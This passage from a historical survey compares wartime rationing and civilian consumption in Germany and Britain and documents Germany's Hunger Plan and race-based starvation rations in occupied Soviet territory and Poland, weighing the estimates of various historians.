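The index was only 9% lower in 1943 than in 1937, but it was 20% lower than in 1939. By 1944 it was 27% below its 1939 level. The index and Klein's accounts move closely together from 1939 onwards, but they differ for 1939 itself, when the index rises by 8% and Klein's figure hardly changes.

Takeda does not state whether the index is a total or an average per person, or what territory it covers. This matters because Germany annexed Austria and the Sudetenland in 1938, adding about ten million people to a population of 68 million. A national total would have risen even if nobody had consumed more. The series is almost certainly the one that Harrison and Voth take from the British bombing survey, since the two match to the nearest percentage point when put on the same base year. Harrison and Voth call it civilian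 "outlays", which suggests a total.

Overy's estimate of consumption per head suggests that the index may measure total consumption in a growing country. With 1938 as 100, the index stands at 88 in 1942 and Overy's figure at 75. Both can be right if the population covered grew by 17%, and the annexations of 1938 alone added about 15%. This evidence is not conclusive, because the index also rose by 9% between 1936 and 1937, before Germany annexed anything. If the index is a total, consumption per head fell much more steeply than the index did, and by 1944 may have been down by close to a third from 1938. However, if Overy divided by the whole population, including men in uniform, each remaining civilian lost somewhat less than a quarter by 1942.

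The index partly supports Kaldor's side on one point. In Harrison and Voth's comparison with British figures, total consumer outlays in 1942 were 81% of their 1939 level in Germany and 79% in Britain. German households as a group had therefore not obviously cut back more than British ones since the war began, but they had started out poorer and their money was buying worse goods.

Incomes don't show how much German civilians gave up, because there was too little to buy. Workers' weekly wages rose by about 14% between 1938 and 1944, and the official cost of living rose by 13%. Between 1939 and 1943, Germans deposited over 40 billion marks more in savings banks than they withdrew. Buchheim treats this as forced saving, a plain case of repressed inflation. The currency reform of 1948 wiped out nearly all of these savings.

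### Rations, and what people ate

The government began rationing food, soap, coal, clothes and shoes on 28 August 1939, four days before it invaded Poland. From late September the food ration depended on age and on how hard a person worked. A heavy labourer got twice as much meat as an ordinary adult, whom officials called a "normal consumer". Buchheim reconstructed the full series of rations from the papers of an official at a Berlin food research office.

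| Weekly ration of a normal consumer, grams | Bread | Meat | Fat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 1939 | 2,400 | 500 | 270 |
| June 1941 | 2,250 | 400 | 269 |
| April 1942 | 2,000 | 300 | 206 |
| October 1942 | 2,250 | 350 | 206 |
| May 1943 | 2,325 | 250 | 219 |
| October 1944 | 2,225 | 250 | 219 |
| April 1945 | 1,700 | 250 | 125 |
| *For comparison: 1916* | 1,400 | 250 | 100 |

The first real shock came in April 1942, when the government cut the bread ration by 11% and the meat and fat rations by about a quarter because officials could not be sure of feeding everyone until the next harvest. The 1940 harvest had been 22% smaller than that of 1939, and the government had kept up the bread ration by drawing on its stocks of bread grain, which fell from 4.6 million tons in July 1940 to just under 1 million a year later. Farmers were also short of feed, and commercial slaughterers killed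 fewer than half as many pigs in 1941–42 as before the war.

Secret police reports that spring recorded workers complaining of constant hunger and claiming that people had eaten better in the First World War. They were wrong, as the last row of the table shows, but this was the comparison the leadership least wanted to hear. When the new harvest came in, the government hurried to raise rations again. In October 1942 the bread ration returned to its old level and the meat ration regained half of what it had lost, but the fat ration did not change. Seven months later the government cut the meat ration again, to half its 1939 level, and gave people a little more bread to make up for it.

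Calorie figures for wartime Germany differ depending on whether they measure available food or rations. Takeda gives 2,800 to 2,900 calories per person per day for 1939 to 1943, which is the food available to the population, including the people who grew it. Harrison and Voth quote a series that covers only townspeople's rations, in which each member of a worker's family got 2,435 calories in 1939–40, 1,928 in 1941–42 and 2,078 in 1942–43.

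According to a wartime study that Buchheim cites, German civilians had an average of 2,740 calories a day in 1942–43. People who depended on ration cards had 2,410, while farming households that fed themselves had over 3,700, which raised the average. Farming households were about a fifth of the population, so the weighted average comes to nearly 2,700, close to the reported figure. The study's 2,410 is some 330 calories higher than the 2,078 in Harrison and Voth's series, probably because the two calculations count different foods, most likely potatoes.

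Even 2,410 is an average of people in very different positions. Small children received more food than they needed, while about seven million adults whose physical work officials did not class as heavy received rations covering roughly three-quarters of their minimum needs. Families could pool their food. In Buchheim's example, a heavy labourer, his working wife and their three children aged twelve, seven and one and a half together needed just under 11,400 calories a day and received 12,630, although neither parent's own ration was sufficient. Had each child been four years older, the family would have fallen slightly short. Childless adults in towns had nobody to share with and fared worst.

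A medical student in Berlin tested the ration on himself in January and February 1942, before the April cut, by eating exactly what his cards allowed. He lost 3.5% of his body weight in four weeks. In May 1943 an SS report described teachers and officials as tired, irritable and on average at least 15 kg lighter than before. That loss seems high for people whose rations supposedly met 95% of their needs. The SS may have exaggerated it, or the official estimate of need may have been too low.

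The calories also came from poorer food. By 1943–44, Germans on average ate half as much meat as before the war and a little over half as much fat, but a third more potatoes and 50 percent more vegetables, largely cabbage. Millers left more of the husk in the flour, and brewers watered the beer.

Some people evaded rationing, while others received much less than the standard ration. In 1942 investigators found that a Berlin delicatessen owner, August Nöthling, had been supplying ministers and generals without ration coupons. The interior minister's household alone had received 125 kg of poultry. Hitler covered up the matter, and Nöthling killed himself in custody. Jews had been excluded from special rations since 1939, and from October 1942 they received no meat. Foreign forced labourers had separate ration scales, which were far lower for Poles and Soviet citizens.

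### Clothes and shoes

The government protected bread much more carefully than anything else and was more willing to restrict goods that people could do without for a while, such as clothing. Under the first two clothing cards, from November 1939 to the autumn of 1941, an adult had about eleven points a month. A dress cost 42 points, a cardigan 28, a man's shirt 24, a blouse 20 and a pair of socks 6. In six months a couple could buy a dress, a cardigan, a shirt, a blouse and three pairs of socks. In 1937 the same clothes would have cost 22 to 34 marks, while an average working-class household spent 40 marks on adults' outer clothing every six months. So clothing purchases had already fallen substantially in the years that Milward considered almost painless.

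The clothing allowance fell to eight and a half points a month with the third card and five with the fourth. In August 1943 the government suspended adult clothing cards and reserved the remaining clothing for workers who needed work clothes and people who had lost everything in air raids. Shoes required a special permit from the beginning, and anyone with two usable pairs was ineligible. More than a fifth of the textile material that German mills processed in 1943 was yarn spun from paper.

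This evidence makes it hard to accept the historian Götz Aly's 2005 claim that, thanks to plunder, Germans lived better during the Second World War than ever before. The claim has some merit for food, because the ration would have been much smaller without foreign supplies.

### What occupied Europe paid

Germany charged the countries it occupied far more than the occupation cost and used the money to buy their goods. Harrison and Voth cite an estimate of 93.6 billion marks for the net contribution of occupied and dependent Europe over the whole war, equal to nearly a year of Germany's pre-war output. Only 9.3 billion came from the occupied east, which Germany had gone to war to exploit. In 1943 France alone paid more than 40% of all occupation charges, and in total it supplied resources equal to 9% of German output.

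The eastern figure is low because the region was poor and the war had caused so much destruction there. It is also incomplete, because official accounts often omitted goods that the army seized without payment and ate on the spot. This was common in the east, where German planners had intended millions to starve so that the troops could live off the land. The east also supplied workers to Germany, where by 1944 one in five civilian workers in industry, transport and farming was a foreigner.

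Foreign labour may have contributed as much to German diets as foreign food. In the First World War the army took men from the farms, and by 1917 farm output had fallen by about 40%. In the Second, up to 2.5 million foreign workers and prisoners of war replaced farm workers who had been called up, so output was only 10% below its 1939 level in 1943 and 15% below in 1944. Foreign deliveries also covered about 12% of the grain and a fifth of the meat that German soldiers and civilians consumed between 1939 and 1944. Much of this food never entered Germany, because troops stationed in France or Ukraine ate it there, so German farms did not have to feed them.

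Aly emphasizes the parcels that soldiers sent home, and from 1942 men going on leave could bring back as much food as they could carry. Buchheim calculates that all this private buying averaged only pfennigs per person per week across 70 million civilians, though some families gained a lot from it. He also rejects Aly's estimate that Jews and foreigners bore 70% of Germany's war costs, because it ignores the huge sums that the government borrowed from its own citizens. The historian Hein Klemann estimates that occupied countries covered under 30% of war spending.

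### Bombed housing and the collapse of 1945

Housing was the largest lasting loss. The British air force deliberately attacked working-class districts from 1942, on the theory that people without homes could not work. By the end of the war, bombs had destroyed two-fifths of the urban housing in what became West Germany and West Berlin. Residential building had also stopped. In the year to November 1944, the government moved 4,100 factories out of reach of the bombers. This used more than 70% of the country's building materials and left little for repairing homes. At the end of the war the towns were short of 4.3 million dwellings, and in 1946 they had 2.3 million fewer inhabitants than in 1939.

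Civilians also bore much of the industrial losses from bombing. After the war a British team compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 that had hardly been touched. Between April 1943 and June 1944, total industrial output in the bombed towns fell 13.7% behind the others, but war production fell only 6% behind, because managers had moved workers and materials from civilian goods to weapons. Harrison and Voth describe the civilian economy as a shock absorber. They think that by 1944 little more could be taken from it, and that fear of another 1918 then stopped the government from taking more from households. This is compatible with Overy's account of a government determined to protect a minimum standard of living, since by then most people had little more than that.

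Food supplies worsened from the beginning of 1944 and fell sharply after August. As the Allies freed occupied countries, Germany lost the food those countries had supplied and also had to feed the retreating troops those countries had been feeding. Officials hid the first cuts by replacing part of the fat ration with fatty pork, some of it from livestock they had driven back from the approaching front. In May 1944 the food ministry laid claim to the potatoes in the cellars of bombed houses.

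Until 1943 German civilians died at about the same rate as people in England and Wales, although tuberculosis had roughly doubled since 1938 and scarlet fever had tripled. National statistics end there, but Bavarian figures continue. In 1944 the death rate rose from 127 to 145 per 10,000 in the Bavarian countryside and from 122 to 191 in the towns. The urban figure probably includes people killed in air raids, so hunger and disease are unlikely to account for all of the difference. Worker families' rations averaged 1,671 calories a day in 1944–45. They were lowest after the surrender, at 1,412 calories in 1945–46, when Germans depended on what their damaged country could grow and what the occupying powers sent.

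## Britain, 1939 to 1945: a deep mobilization with a protected minimum

Britain devoted more than half of its national expenditure to the war in every year from 1941 to 1944, yet consumption per head fell only about half as much as in Germany. Household spending fell from 78.8% of total spending in 1938 to 51.9% in 1943, according to Stephen Broadberry's chapter in Broadberry and Harrison. Civilians lost less than those shares suggest, because total output was growing and several million people had moved into the forces.

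Wartime statisticians also measured civilian purchases at pre-war prices. Hancock and Gowing (1949) reprint the results in *The Civilian Economy*, a chapter of their official history of the British war economy.

| Purchases per head in Britain, 1938 to 1944 | Change |
|---|---|
| All consumer goods and services | −16% |
| Food | −11% |
| Clothing and footwear | −34% |
| Metal and electrical household goods (1935 to 1943) | −82% |
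| Other household goods (to 1943) | −51% |
| Private motoring | −95% |
| Fuel and power | −2% |
| Rent, rates and water | +9% |
| Alcohol and tobacco | +8% |
| Amusements (to 1943) | +10% |
| Public transport (to 1943) | +13% |

Nearly all of the overall fall had happened by 1941, and total purchases hardly changed after that. The rise in housing is misleading because the figure is rent, rates and water charges divided among the remaining civilians, with no adjustment for crowding or broken roofs. In the same comparison, American consumption per head rose by 16% between 1939 and 1944, though economists later disputed that figure.

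### What people ate

British, American and Canadian officials jointly estimated that the food available in Britain provided 2,984 calories per person per day before the war, 2,772 in 1940, 2,795 in 1941 and 2,827 in 1943. Hammond (1951), in *Food*, the official history of wartime food policy, warns against taking the last digits seriously, because converting certain foods into calories differently could shift the totals by more than 100. Hammond concludes that supplies dropped a little when rationing began and then stayed level.

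Britons kept up their calorie intake by eating more starch, so food consumption, valued at pre-war prices, fell by about twice as much as calorie intake did.

| Supplies for civilians, pounds per head per year | Before the war | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 176 | 275 |
| Grain products | 210 | 253 |
| Vegetables | 108 | 125 |
| Milk and cheese (as milk solids) | 38 | 49 |
| Meat and bacon | 110 | 96 |
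| Fats | 45 | 39 |
| Sugar | 110 | 76 |
| Fruit and tomatoes | 141 | 94 |

### How rationing worked

Food rationing began on 8 January 1940 with bacon, butter and sugar. Each customer registered with one shop, and the Ministry of Food sent that shop enough to supply everyone on its list, so the ration was a guaranteed amount. After January 1942 the weekly rations of fats and sugar stayed at 8 ounces (227 grams) each for most of the rest of the war. The fat ration was only slightly larger than that of a German "normal consumer" after the cuts of April 1942. The bigger difference was that people in Britain could buy as much bread and potatoes as they wanted.

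British adults all had the same basic ration, whereas Germany gave heavy labourers more. The trade unions opposed different rations for different jobs, partly because it was hard to decide which jobs counted as heavy. Workers who needed more energy filled up on bread or ate in canteens, which took no coupons. Restaurants took no coupons either, and from 1942 the government limited the number of courses and capped the price of a meal at five shillings. Local councils and voluntary bodies also ran some 2,160 cheap British Restaurants, which served 600,000 meals a day in 1943, according to the British Geriatrics Society's *As We Once Were*.

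The points scheme, introduced in 1941, covered foods that the ministry could not guarantee to everyone. People had a stock of points to use on any food in the scheme. To steer demand towards whatever was plentiful, officials raised or lowered the number of points each food required. A committee had considered almost the same idea in 1918 and rejected it.

Britain nearly rationed bread in 1942, when ships were very scarce. Economists in the War Cabinet's secretariat argued that a bread ration would cut waste, and the prime minister, Winston Churchill, took up the idea. The ministry objected that two people of the same build doing the same work can need quite different amounts of food. A ration big enough for the hungriest would save nothing, because people tend to take whatever they are allowed, and a smaller one would leave some workers hungry. Hammond accepts the principle but thinks the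 ministry exaggerated the danger. Families share food, and a 10% cut in bread would have removed only 4% of the average person's calories. Shipping then improved, and the government postponed the plan until after the war.

Some groups received extra provisions. From October 1941, children, expectant and nursing mothers, hospitals, schools and certain invalids had first claim on milk. From that December, young children and mothers could also get cod-liver oil and orange juice free or at low prices, and patients with certain illnesses could get additional rations if they had a medical certificate.

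The government held down the prices of essentials so that people could afford their rations. Its subsidies, mostly on food, rose from £72 million in 1940 to £215 million in 1944. Even so, some families struggled. Before the 1942 pay reviews, an army private's wife with two children received 38 shillings a week, less than half the 85-shilling minimum wage that underground coalminers won that June. By 1944 the allowance had risen to 60 shillings.

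The government controlled household goods mainly by restricting what factories could make. Under the Utility scheme, manufacturers produced clothes, furniture and other essentials to official specifications and sold them at fixed maximum prices. Officials also banned a long list of luxuries, including jewellery and bird cages. Only people with a special need, such as newly married couples and bombed-out families, could get a permit for furniture. The Board of Trade considered rationing bedding, pans, crockery and cutlery but gave up when it found that supplies would allow each person to spend only about 1¾ pence a week. Clothes were already on coupons, and in spring 1942 the government cut the ration by about a quarter, leaving adults with roughly half of what they had bought before the war.

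People saved more because there was so little to buy. In *Household Behaviour in Ireland, Sweden, the US and the UK under Rationing* (2021), FitzGerald, Kenny and Lopez Cermeno find that real household income after tax stayed within 4% of its 1938 level throughout the war, while the share saved rose from 6.3% to 23.7% in 1943. They calculate savings by subtracting spending from income, so the rise is more reliable than the exact rates.

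### A three-month test of a severe ration

Could people work on far less than they were used to? Two Cambridge nutritionists, Robert McCance and Elsie Widdowson, tried to find out in late 1939 by experimenting on themselves and five other volunteers. They estimated what Britain could grow if German attacks closed its ports, and lived on that for three months. The Royal Society's *World war food* (2020) lists each person's weekly allowance:

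- 1 pound of meat and fish combined
- 5 ounces of sugar
- 4 ounces of fats
- 4 ounces of cheese
- 6 ounces of home-grown fruit
- 1 egg

They also had a quarter pint of milk a day and unlimited bread and home-grown vegetables. The rationed amounts were less than half, and in some cases less than a third, of average pre-war consumption. In January 1940 the group, still on the diet, spent a fortnight in the Lake District, walking and climbing harder than they ever had. Widdowson later recalled that the food was rather filling. The main weakness they found was a shortage of calcium from eating so little dairy, according to the Science Museum's *How to survive a Christmas on rations*. They recommended adding chalk to bread, and the government made this compulsory despite criticism.

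The experiment is good evidence that fit, motivated adults can do hard physical work for a few months on very little meat, fat and sugar if they have all the bread they want. It followed seven volunteers for three months, so it cannot show how the diet would affect children, pregnant women or the elderly over several years. The real ration was also more generous, with twice as much fat.

These findings probably mattered less to the decision to leave bread unrationed than the Royal Society suggests in calling them a key influence. Britain had not rationed bread in the First World War, the food planner William Beveridge had recommended the same policy in 1936, and in 1939 the food minister told the War Cabinet that rationing bread would be a starving nation's last resort. Hammond also reports that officials set the first rations without scientific advice, based on available supplies.

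### The argument over a minimum

In June 1940 the MP David Adams asked the government to guarantee everyone a minimum diet based on nutritional research, free for those who could not afford it. In reply, the government promised only that the import and farming programmes would aim to supply enough of the essential foods (Hansard, 1940).

Soon afterwards a committee of scientists advising the War Cabinet proposed such a minimum. Their "basal diet" gave each person 12 ounces of bread, 16 of potatoes, 6 of other vegetables, 2 of oatmeal, 1 of fat and just over half a pint of milk a day. It was meant to keep people healthy, and they would eat more on top of it for the energy to work. Some officials thought the scientists wanted to impose the diet at once, but the committee's chairman explained in a letter that July that this was not yet necessary, because the country had plenty of food and most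 ports were open. The War Cabinet circulated the letter as *Copy of a letter from the Chairman to the Lord Privy Seal* (1940).

Officials in the food and farming ministries still disliked the plan. It would have required people to eat ten times as much oatmeal as they did, and farmers to grow over a million more tons of oats. One official privately told the food minister that the objections would "put the basal diet to sleep for the duration of the war". Hammond blames both sides. The scientists had not made clear whether their amounts were for a typical man or an average over the whole population. So much oatmeal could also have caused a calcium deficiency if milk ran short, and nobody could guarantee a harvest. But the officials used these flaws as an excuse not to plan ahead at all.

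By 1942 civilians had already given up a great deal, and ministers wanted to know how much further they could cut supplies of food and other goods without damaging efficiency and morale. Hancock and Gowing explain that nobody found a formula because experts could not say with certainty how many calories people needed, let alone how many clothes or how much coal, and because the minimum rose as the war went on. A country can stop making saucepans for a year without much harm, because kitchens and shops are full of them, but by the fourth year people are spending hours looking for one.

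The hardest decisions concerned things that nobody strictly needed. Tobacco, cinemas, horse racing and flowers used ships and labour, but they might also help tired people to keep working. Ministers decided case by case, largely by their sense of the public mood. In March 1942 they abolished the basic petrol ration for private cars. The same month they were asked to find shipping for 112,000 tons of tobacco so that smokers could have as much as they wanted, and they agreed to protect the tobacco. That summer they abandoned a plan to ration household fuel, partly because of public opposition.

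Hancock and Gowing judge that Britain got the level of austerity about right, since civilians gave up huge resources for the war and morale held for six years. This shows that people could bear the cuts, but the government never tried deeper ones, so it is unknown whether those would have done harm.

### Did rationing make people healthier?

Deaths of infants and of mothers in childbirth rose or stopped falling early in the war, then fell to record lows, well below the pre-war trend. National Geographic's *The radical wartime diet that saved Britain in World War II* repeats a popular view that the British "ate the healthiest diet they had ever enjoyed". Hammond agrees that the average diet improved and public health held up well, but finds few health gains that can be traced mainly to food.

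The case for food policy rests mostly on bread and milk. After 1942 the diet contained much more calcium, iron and B vitamins, largely because millers kept more of the wheat grain in the flour and added chalk to it. Almost everyone ate bread and so benefited. The ministry had adopted the darker flour to save shipping, and scientists only advised on how much of the grain to keep. Milk went to people who had previously drunk little, and in some industrial areas consumption per head tripled between 1935 and 1943.

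The special foods for mothers and babies are a less convincing explanation for the fall in deaths. As late as 1944, families collected only 57% of the orange juice and 30% of the cod-liver oil they were entitled to. Poor families could also afford more food of every kind because nearly everyone had work, which would have improved their diets even without rationing.

Better data on poor households might have separated these causes. The government surveyed what families ate throughout the war. Its report *The Urban Working Class Household Diet 1940-1949* explains that the survey concentrated on working-class households in towns because they would show most clearly whether the policy was working. Hammond complains that the wartime results appeared mainly as averages, which hide the people who were going short. One later analysis found that in both 1941 and 1943 about 40% of the families surveyed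 were getting less than 96% of their estimated calorie needs. But the survey missed meals eaten away from home, and a gap of 4% is within the margin of error. Food policy very likely helped to prevent a decline in health and contributed to the improvement, but this evidence doesn't show how much was due to food policy and how much to full employment.

### Housing

The government protected housing much less well than food. House-building had almost stopped in 1939, while bombs destroyed homes, the armed forces requisitioned others, and people moved from the coast to inland towns. By the end of 1942, according to Hancock and Gowing, 2.5 million families were living in bombed houses that had received only emergency repairs. Another 300,000 families were in houses that were officially slums or would have been in peacetime, and a vast number more were in overcrowded homes.

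The health minister warned that this would damage morale. Early in 1943 the War Cabinet agreed to start repairing some of the 97,000 houses that bombs had made uninhabitable, and to build 3,000 rural cottages if possible. The work went slowly, and by mid-year conditions were worse than ever. In the spring of 1944 officials expected to finish all possible repairs by December, but German flying bombs and rockets began to hit more houses.

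### What made the squeeze bearable

Rising output covered much of the extra war spending. Britain could also cut most of its exports and keep importing, because the Allies controlled the sea. David Edgerton argues in Broadberry and Harrison that Britain's wealth and its dependence on foreign trade were strengths in wartime.

Imports of food and animal feed fell by half, from 22.5 million tons a year before the war to 11.2 million in 1944. The shortage of ships was a bigger problem than sinkings, which destroyed at most about 5% of food cargoes in any year. Feed accounted for over two-fifths of the drop in imports, falling from 5.1 million tons to 0.2 million. The number of pigs fell from 4.4 million to 1.8 million by 1943. Germany had cut its pig herd too, in 1915, but Britain could still import wheat, and its farmers doubled their harvests of wheat and potatoes.

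Britain at first had to pay for American supplies in dollars, and by late 1940 it was running out of dollars and of securities it could sell for them. That September the chancellor refused to spend them on food, writing that "to prefer bacon to aeroplanes, aluminium or tanks seems to be impossible". Lend-Lease ended the need to choose between food and arms in 1941. In 1943 it supplied 1.7 million tons of food, about 15% of all food and feed imports. Much of this was cheese, dried egg, canned meat and other foods rich in protein. Hammond thinks Canadian wheat mattered even more and may have saved Britain from starvation.

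The ministry stockpiled some of these supplies. At the end of 1943, a year of famine in British-ruled Bengal, it held 6.7 million tons of food and feed. American officials complained that British stocks were excessive, and Hammond agrees that the ministry repeatedly exaggerated the minimum it needed.

Britain also let its capital run down. The United States and Canada postponed civilian building and repairs too, but they gained enough factories, trucks and ships with peacetime uses to make up for it. Of the three, only Britain ended the war with less capital than it had at the start. Hancock and Gowing think some of these cuts went too deep, because the war lasted six years rather than three.

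### Rationing after 1945

Some shortages worsened after the war. The end of Lend-Lease cut off dried egg before fresh eggs were plentiful again, and a world food shortage led the government to ration bread in 1946 and restrict potatoes for a time in 1947. In the published version of their study, Fitzgerald, Kenny and Cermeño (2022) give two other reasons why rationing lasted so long. Britain owed a great deal and could not afford to import freely, and the new Labour government thought rationing was a fair way to protect people on low incomes. By 1948 households were saving almost nothing and had begun to put their wartime savings into houses, which pushed up prices.

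Clothes rationing ended in 1949. That April the government also stopped rationing sweets, after a survey of households suggested that demand would be manageable. The survey had not included children, who had been saving their pocket money for years, and by August sweets were so scarce that rationing had to return. Meat rationing lasted until July 1954.

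## The Hunger Plan and feeding by usefulness in German-occupied Europe, 1941 to 1945

The Hunger Plan was the German plan of 1941 to feed Germany and its army with Soviet grain by starving tens of millions of Soviet people. German planners ruled out rationing in Soviet cities because it would give the inhabitants a claim on the German administration, just as a British ration book guaranteed its holder a certain amount of food. Yet within months of the invasion in June 1941, German officials were issuing ration scales in those cities, with more food for people whose work they needed.

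### The reasoning of May 1941

The plan came from Herbert Backe, the second-ranking official in the German food ministry. The historian Alex J. Kay credits him with the idea and notes that officials called it the Backe plan. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) reports that Hitler had given Backe a special assignment by February 1941, and that Backe had to hide the preparations even from his own minister.

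On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, Backe met several senior officials, including General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' war economy office. The Nuremberg Trials Project's English version of the minutes, *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), first states that Germany could continue the war only if Russia fed all the German armed forces in the war's third year. It then states that, as a result, "many millions of people will be starved to death". The German original gives the number as tens of millions.

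Three weeks later, on 23 May, the agricultural section of the new Economic Staff East set out the argument at length in guidelines. Hans-Joachim Riecke, a colleague of Backe's from the food ministry, headed the section. The guidelines started from Germany's own shortage. Germany was running down its grain stocks and about to cut its meat ration, and Hitler wanted the ration restored by the autumn. The planners decided that the army must stop eating food from Germany or from countries that supplied Germany. The guidelines, in the Nuremberg trial record reproduced by PHDN (1945), assign a third of the army's provisions to France and the rest to Soviet territory.

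The planners expected the fighting to reduce Soviet harvests, perhaps for years, so any surplus had to come from lower consumption. They calculated that Germany could obtain nearly the old peacetime export surplus if each inhabitant ate 220 kg of grain a year instead of 250, and if horses got a quarter less. In a population of about 170 million, eating 30 kg less per person would save roughly 5 million tons a year.

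A cut of 30 kg is only 12%. Spread evenly, it would have meant hardship for everyone but far fewer deaths than the planners expected. An occupying army, however, could hardly collect it from each of 170 million people. The planners thought Soviet geography would let them take the whole amount from some of the population instead. The surplus grain grew in the black-soil regions of the south and in the Caucasus, while most of the people who depended on it lived in the northern forest zone, which included Moscow and Leningrad. Germany would only have to stop the grain moving north. In Poland, France and Belgium, by contrast, food-growing and food-buying districts lay side by side, and townspeople could always trade directly with farmers.

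The planners estimated that Moscow, Leningrad and the industrial Urals drew 5 to 10 million tons a year from the south. At 250 kg a head, that would feed 20 to 40 million people. Historians usually put the expected death toll at 30 million, in the middle of that range. The guidelines gave no exact number but predicted that "many tens of millions" would become redundant and would either die or have to move to Siberia, although the planners conceded that there would be no trains to take them. They also wrote that sending food north to save these people would reduce supplies to Europe.

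The plan already ranked people by their use to Germany. PHDN's transcript shows that the planners intended to abandon industry throughout the deficit zone except in the oil district south of the Caucasus, which could not feed itself either but would still be supplied because Germany wanted its oil. The planners also considered factories in Belgium and France much more valuable to the German war effort than Russian ones. In instructions dated 1 June, which appear in Nuremberg.media's *12 Commandments of How to Deal With Russians* (2021), Backe told German officials that "output alone is decisive".

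Historians disagree about how widely the leadership shared the plan. Kay compares the meeting of 2 May to the Wannsee conference of January 1942, at which officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, and argues that those present broadly agreed to mass starvation. Arnold and Lübbers reply that two supposed participants were elsewhere that day: Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' operations chief, and Alfred Rosenberg, the future minister for the occupied east. In their view, Backe presented demands that Hitler had already approved, and the minutes record those demands rather than a joint decision. They also argue that Thomas wanted to keep Soviet farms and factories producing.

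Arnold and Lübbers make a good case about who attended. But by their own account, Hitler had accepted before the invasion that millions would die, so the only remaining question is how many others knew and consented. By 23 May the agricultural section was telling its staff that the highest authorities had approved the policy.

### Prisoners of war

The largest group to starve was Soviet prisoners of war in German army camps. Germany captured nearly six million Soviet soldiers, and around three million of them died, with estimates ranging from 2.8 to 3.3 million. Hunger killed most of them, together with cold, typhus, forced marches and shooting. Of the roughly 3.3 million captured by the end of 1941, about two million had died by February 1942.

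Arnold and Lübbers reject the theory that the army chose not to prepare food for prisoners so that they would starve. But by the autumn of 1941 the army's policy was explicit. In October it cut the ration of prisoners who were not working to under 1,500 calories a day. On 13 November its quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, told a meeting of staff officers that prisoners who did not work would have to starve.

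### Occupied towns

In September 1941 Hermann Göring, who was in charge of the economy in the occupied east as head of the Four-Year Plan, set the order in which groups were to be fed. According to PHDN, combat troops came first, followed by other troops in enemy territory, troops at home, German civilians and, last, the people of the occupied territories.

The ration scales of 4 November 1941 set amounts of food according to this order. *Directives for the administration of the occupied territories* (Rosenberg and Musset, 1941) lists the amounts in grams, and *Dying Hungry* (Feferman, 2021) gives the approximate calories.

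| Maximum weekly ration in occupied Soviet towns, grams | Bread | Potatoes | Meat | Fat | Calories per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful work, north and centre | 1,500 | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Useful work, south | 2,000 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Supplement for permanent heavy work | +500 | +1,000 | +100 | +50 | – |
| No significant work | 1,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 70 | 850 |
| Children under 14, and all Jews | 750 | 1,000 | 0 | 35 | 420 |

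At most a fifth of a town's population could qualify as doing useful work, and only staff of businesses operating for Germany's benefit could get the heavy-work supplement. Even if every town had issued every ration in full, the average could not have been much above 1,000 calories. A heavy worker in the south could get slightly more bread than an ordinary consumer in Germany, but only half the meat and little more than half the fat. The ration for someone without useful work was less than half of what an adult needs.

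These were maximum amounts. Local officials could issue food only after they had met the army's needs and the delivery quotas for Germany, and they had orders to start as low as possible so that people would use up any food they had hidden. For the time being, they were to issue no meat or fat and to replace potatoes with beets. Villages got no rations, on the assumption that they could feed themselves. Wall posters were supposed to blame the Soviet side for the shortages. The claim had some truth in it, since retreating Soviet forces had destroyed or removed large stocks of food.

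Large cities often did not get even this. A German report from December 1941 lists Kyiv as receiving no supplies. In Crimea, General Erich von Manstein told the troops that many people in enemy towns would have to starve so that the army could live off local food and send the rest to Germany. Zwangsarbeit in Berlin's *The Hunger Plan* includes the testimony of Sinaida B., who lived through the famine in Kharkiv in the first months of the occupation. By rough estimates, hunger killed around 20,000 people in Kharkiv and perhaps 50,000 in Kyiv.

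### Was the plan carried out?

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda, writing for VoxEU, says the Hunger Plan "never materialised", but that brutal requisitioning in the occupied Soviet territories caused about 4 million deaths. His total including prisoners of war is about 7 million, less than a quarter of the 30 million deaths envisaged in the plan. According to PHDN, the judges at Nuremberg concluded in 1946 that Germany had put into effect the policy of feeding its armies at the cost of Soviet lives. Many historians describe the plan as partly carried out.

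Ó Gráda is right about the original design. The German army never took Moscow or Leningrad and never reached the Urals, so most of the intended victims stayed out of its reach, although those in besieged Leningrad suffered terribly. It also lacked the troops to seal off the towns it held. According to the minutes of 2 May, officials had already warned that Germany would need special units to control the vast areas between the main roads. Townspeople walked to the villages and traded clothes for potatoes, much as Germans had done in 1917. Later, as the war went worse for Germany, the Germans sent part of the urban population to the countryside, which eased the food shortage in the towns.

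The pattern of deaths also differed from the plan. Ukraine and Belarus suffered disproportionately, even though Ukraine was in the surplus zone and the planners had hoped to treat both populations more gently than the Russians. Ukraine alone lost over 3 million people to famine, nearly 8% of its population. People starved where the German army was because the army took their food first.

Saying that the Hunger Plan "never materialised" can mislead, because the planners' two main decisions were in force from the first months of the occupation. The army would live off the land, and the inhabitants would eat only what was left. The Germans failed to close off the north, which changed who died and reduced the number of deaths.

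The number of civilians who starved in occupied Soviet territory is uncertain. The historian Timothy Snyder counts 4.2 million Soviet citizens whom the Germans starved, including prisoners of war and the dead of Leningrad, which leaves only a small number for civilians in occupied territory. Ó Gráda estimates 4 million for those civilians, close to an official Russian figure that includes deaths from disease and lack of medical care as well as hunger. The civilian estimate depends on how many deaths from typhus or pneumonia a historian attributes to lack of food, so it is much less certain than the estimate for prisoners.

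### Rations in occupied Poland

Germany had rationed food in Poland by race since 1939. Commonly quoted daily rations for 1941 are 2,300 to 2,600 calories for Germans living there, 650 to 700 for Poles, and 184 for Jews. Feferman writes that German orders entitled Jews to half the Polish ration, but if those figures are correct, Jews received closer to a quarter.

Nobody could live for long on 700 calories a day, let alone 184. Poles bought food from farmers or on the black market. German planners knew this, and the Hunger Plan had cited Poland as a country that Germany could not seal off. Jews in the ghettos depended on smugglers, many of them children small enough to get through gaps in the walls. Guards shot at smugglers, and sellers raised their prices to cover the risk.

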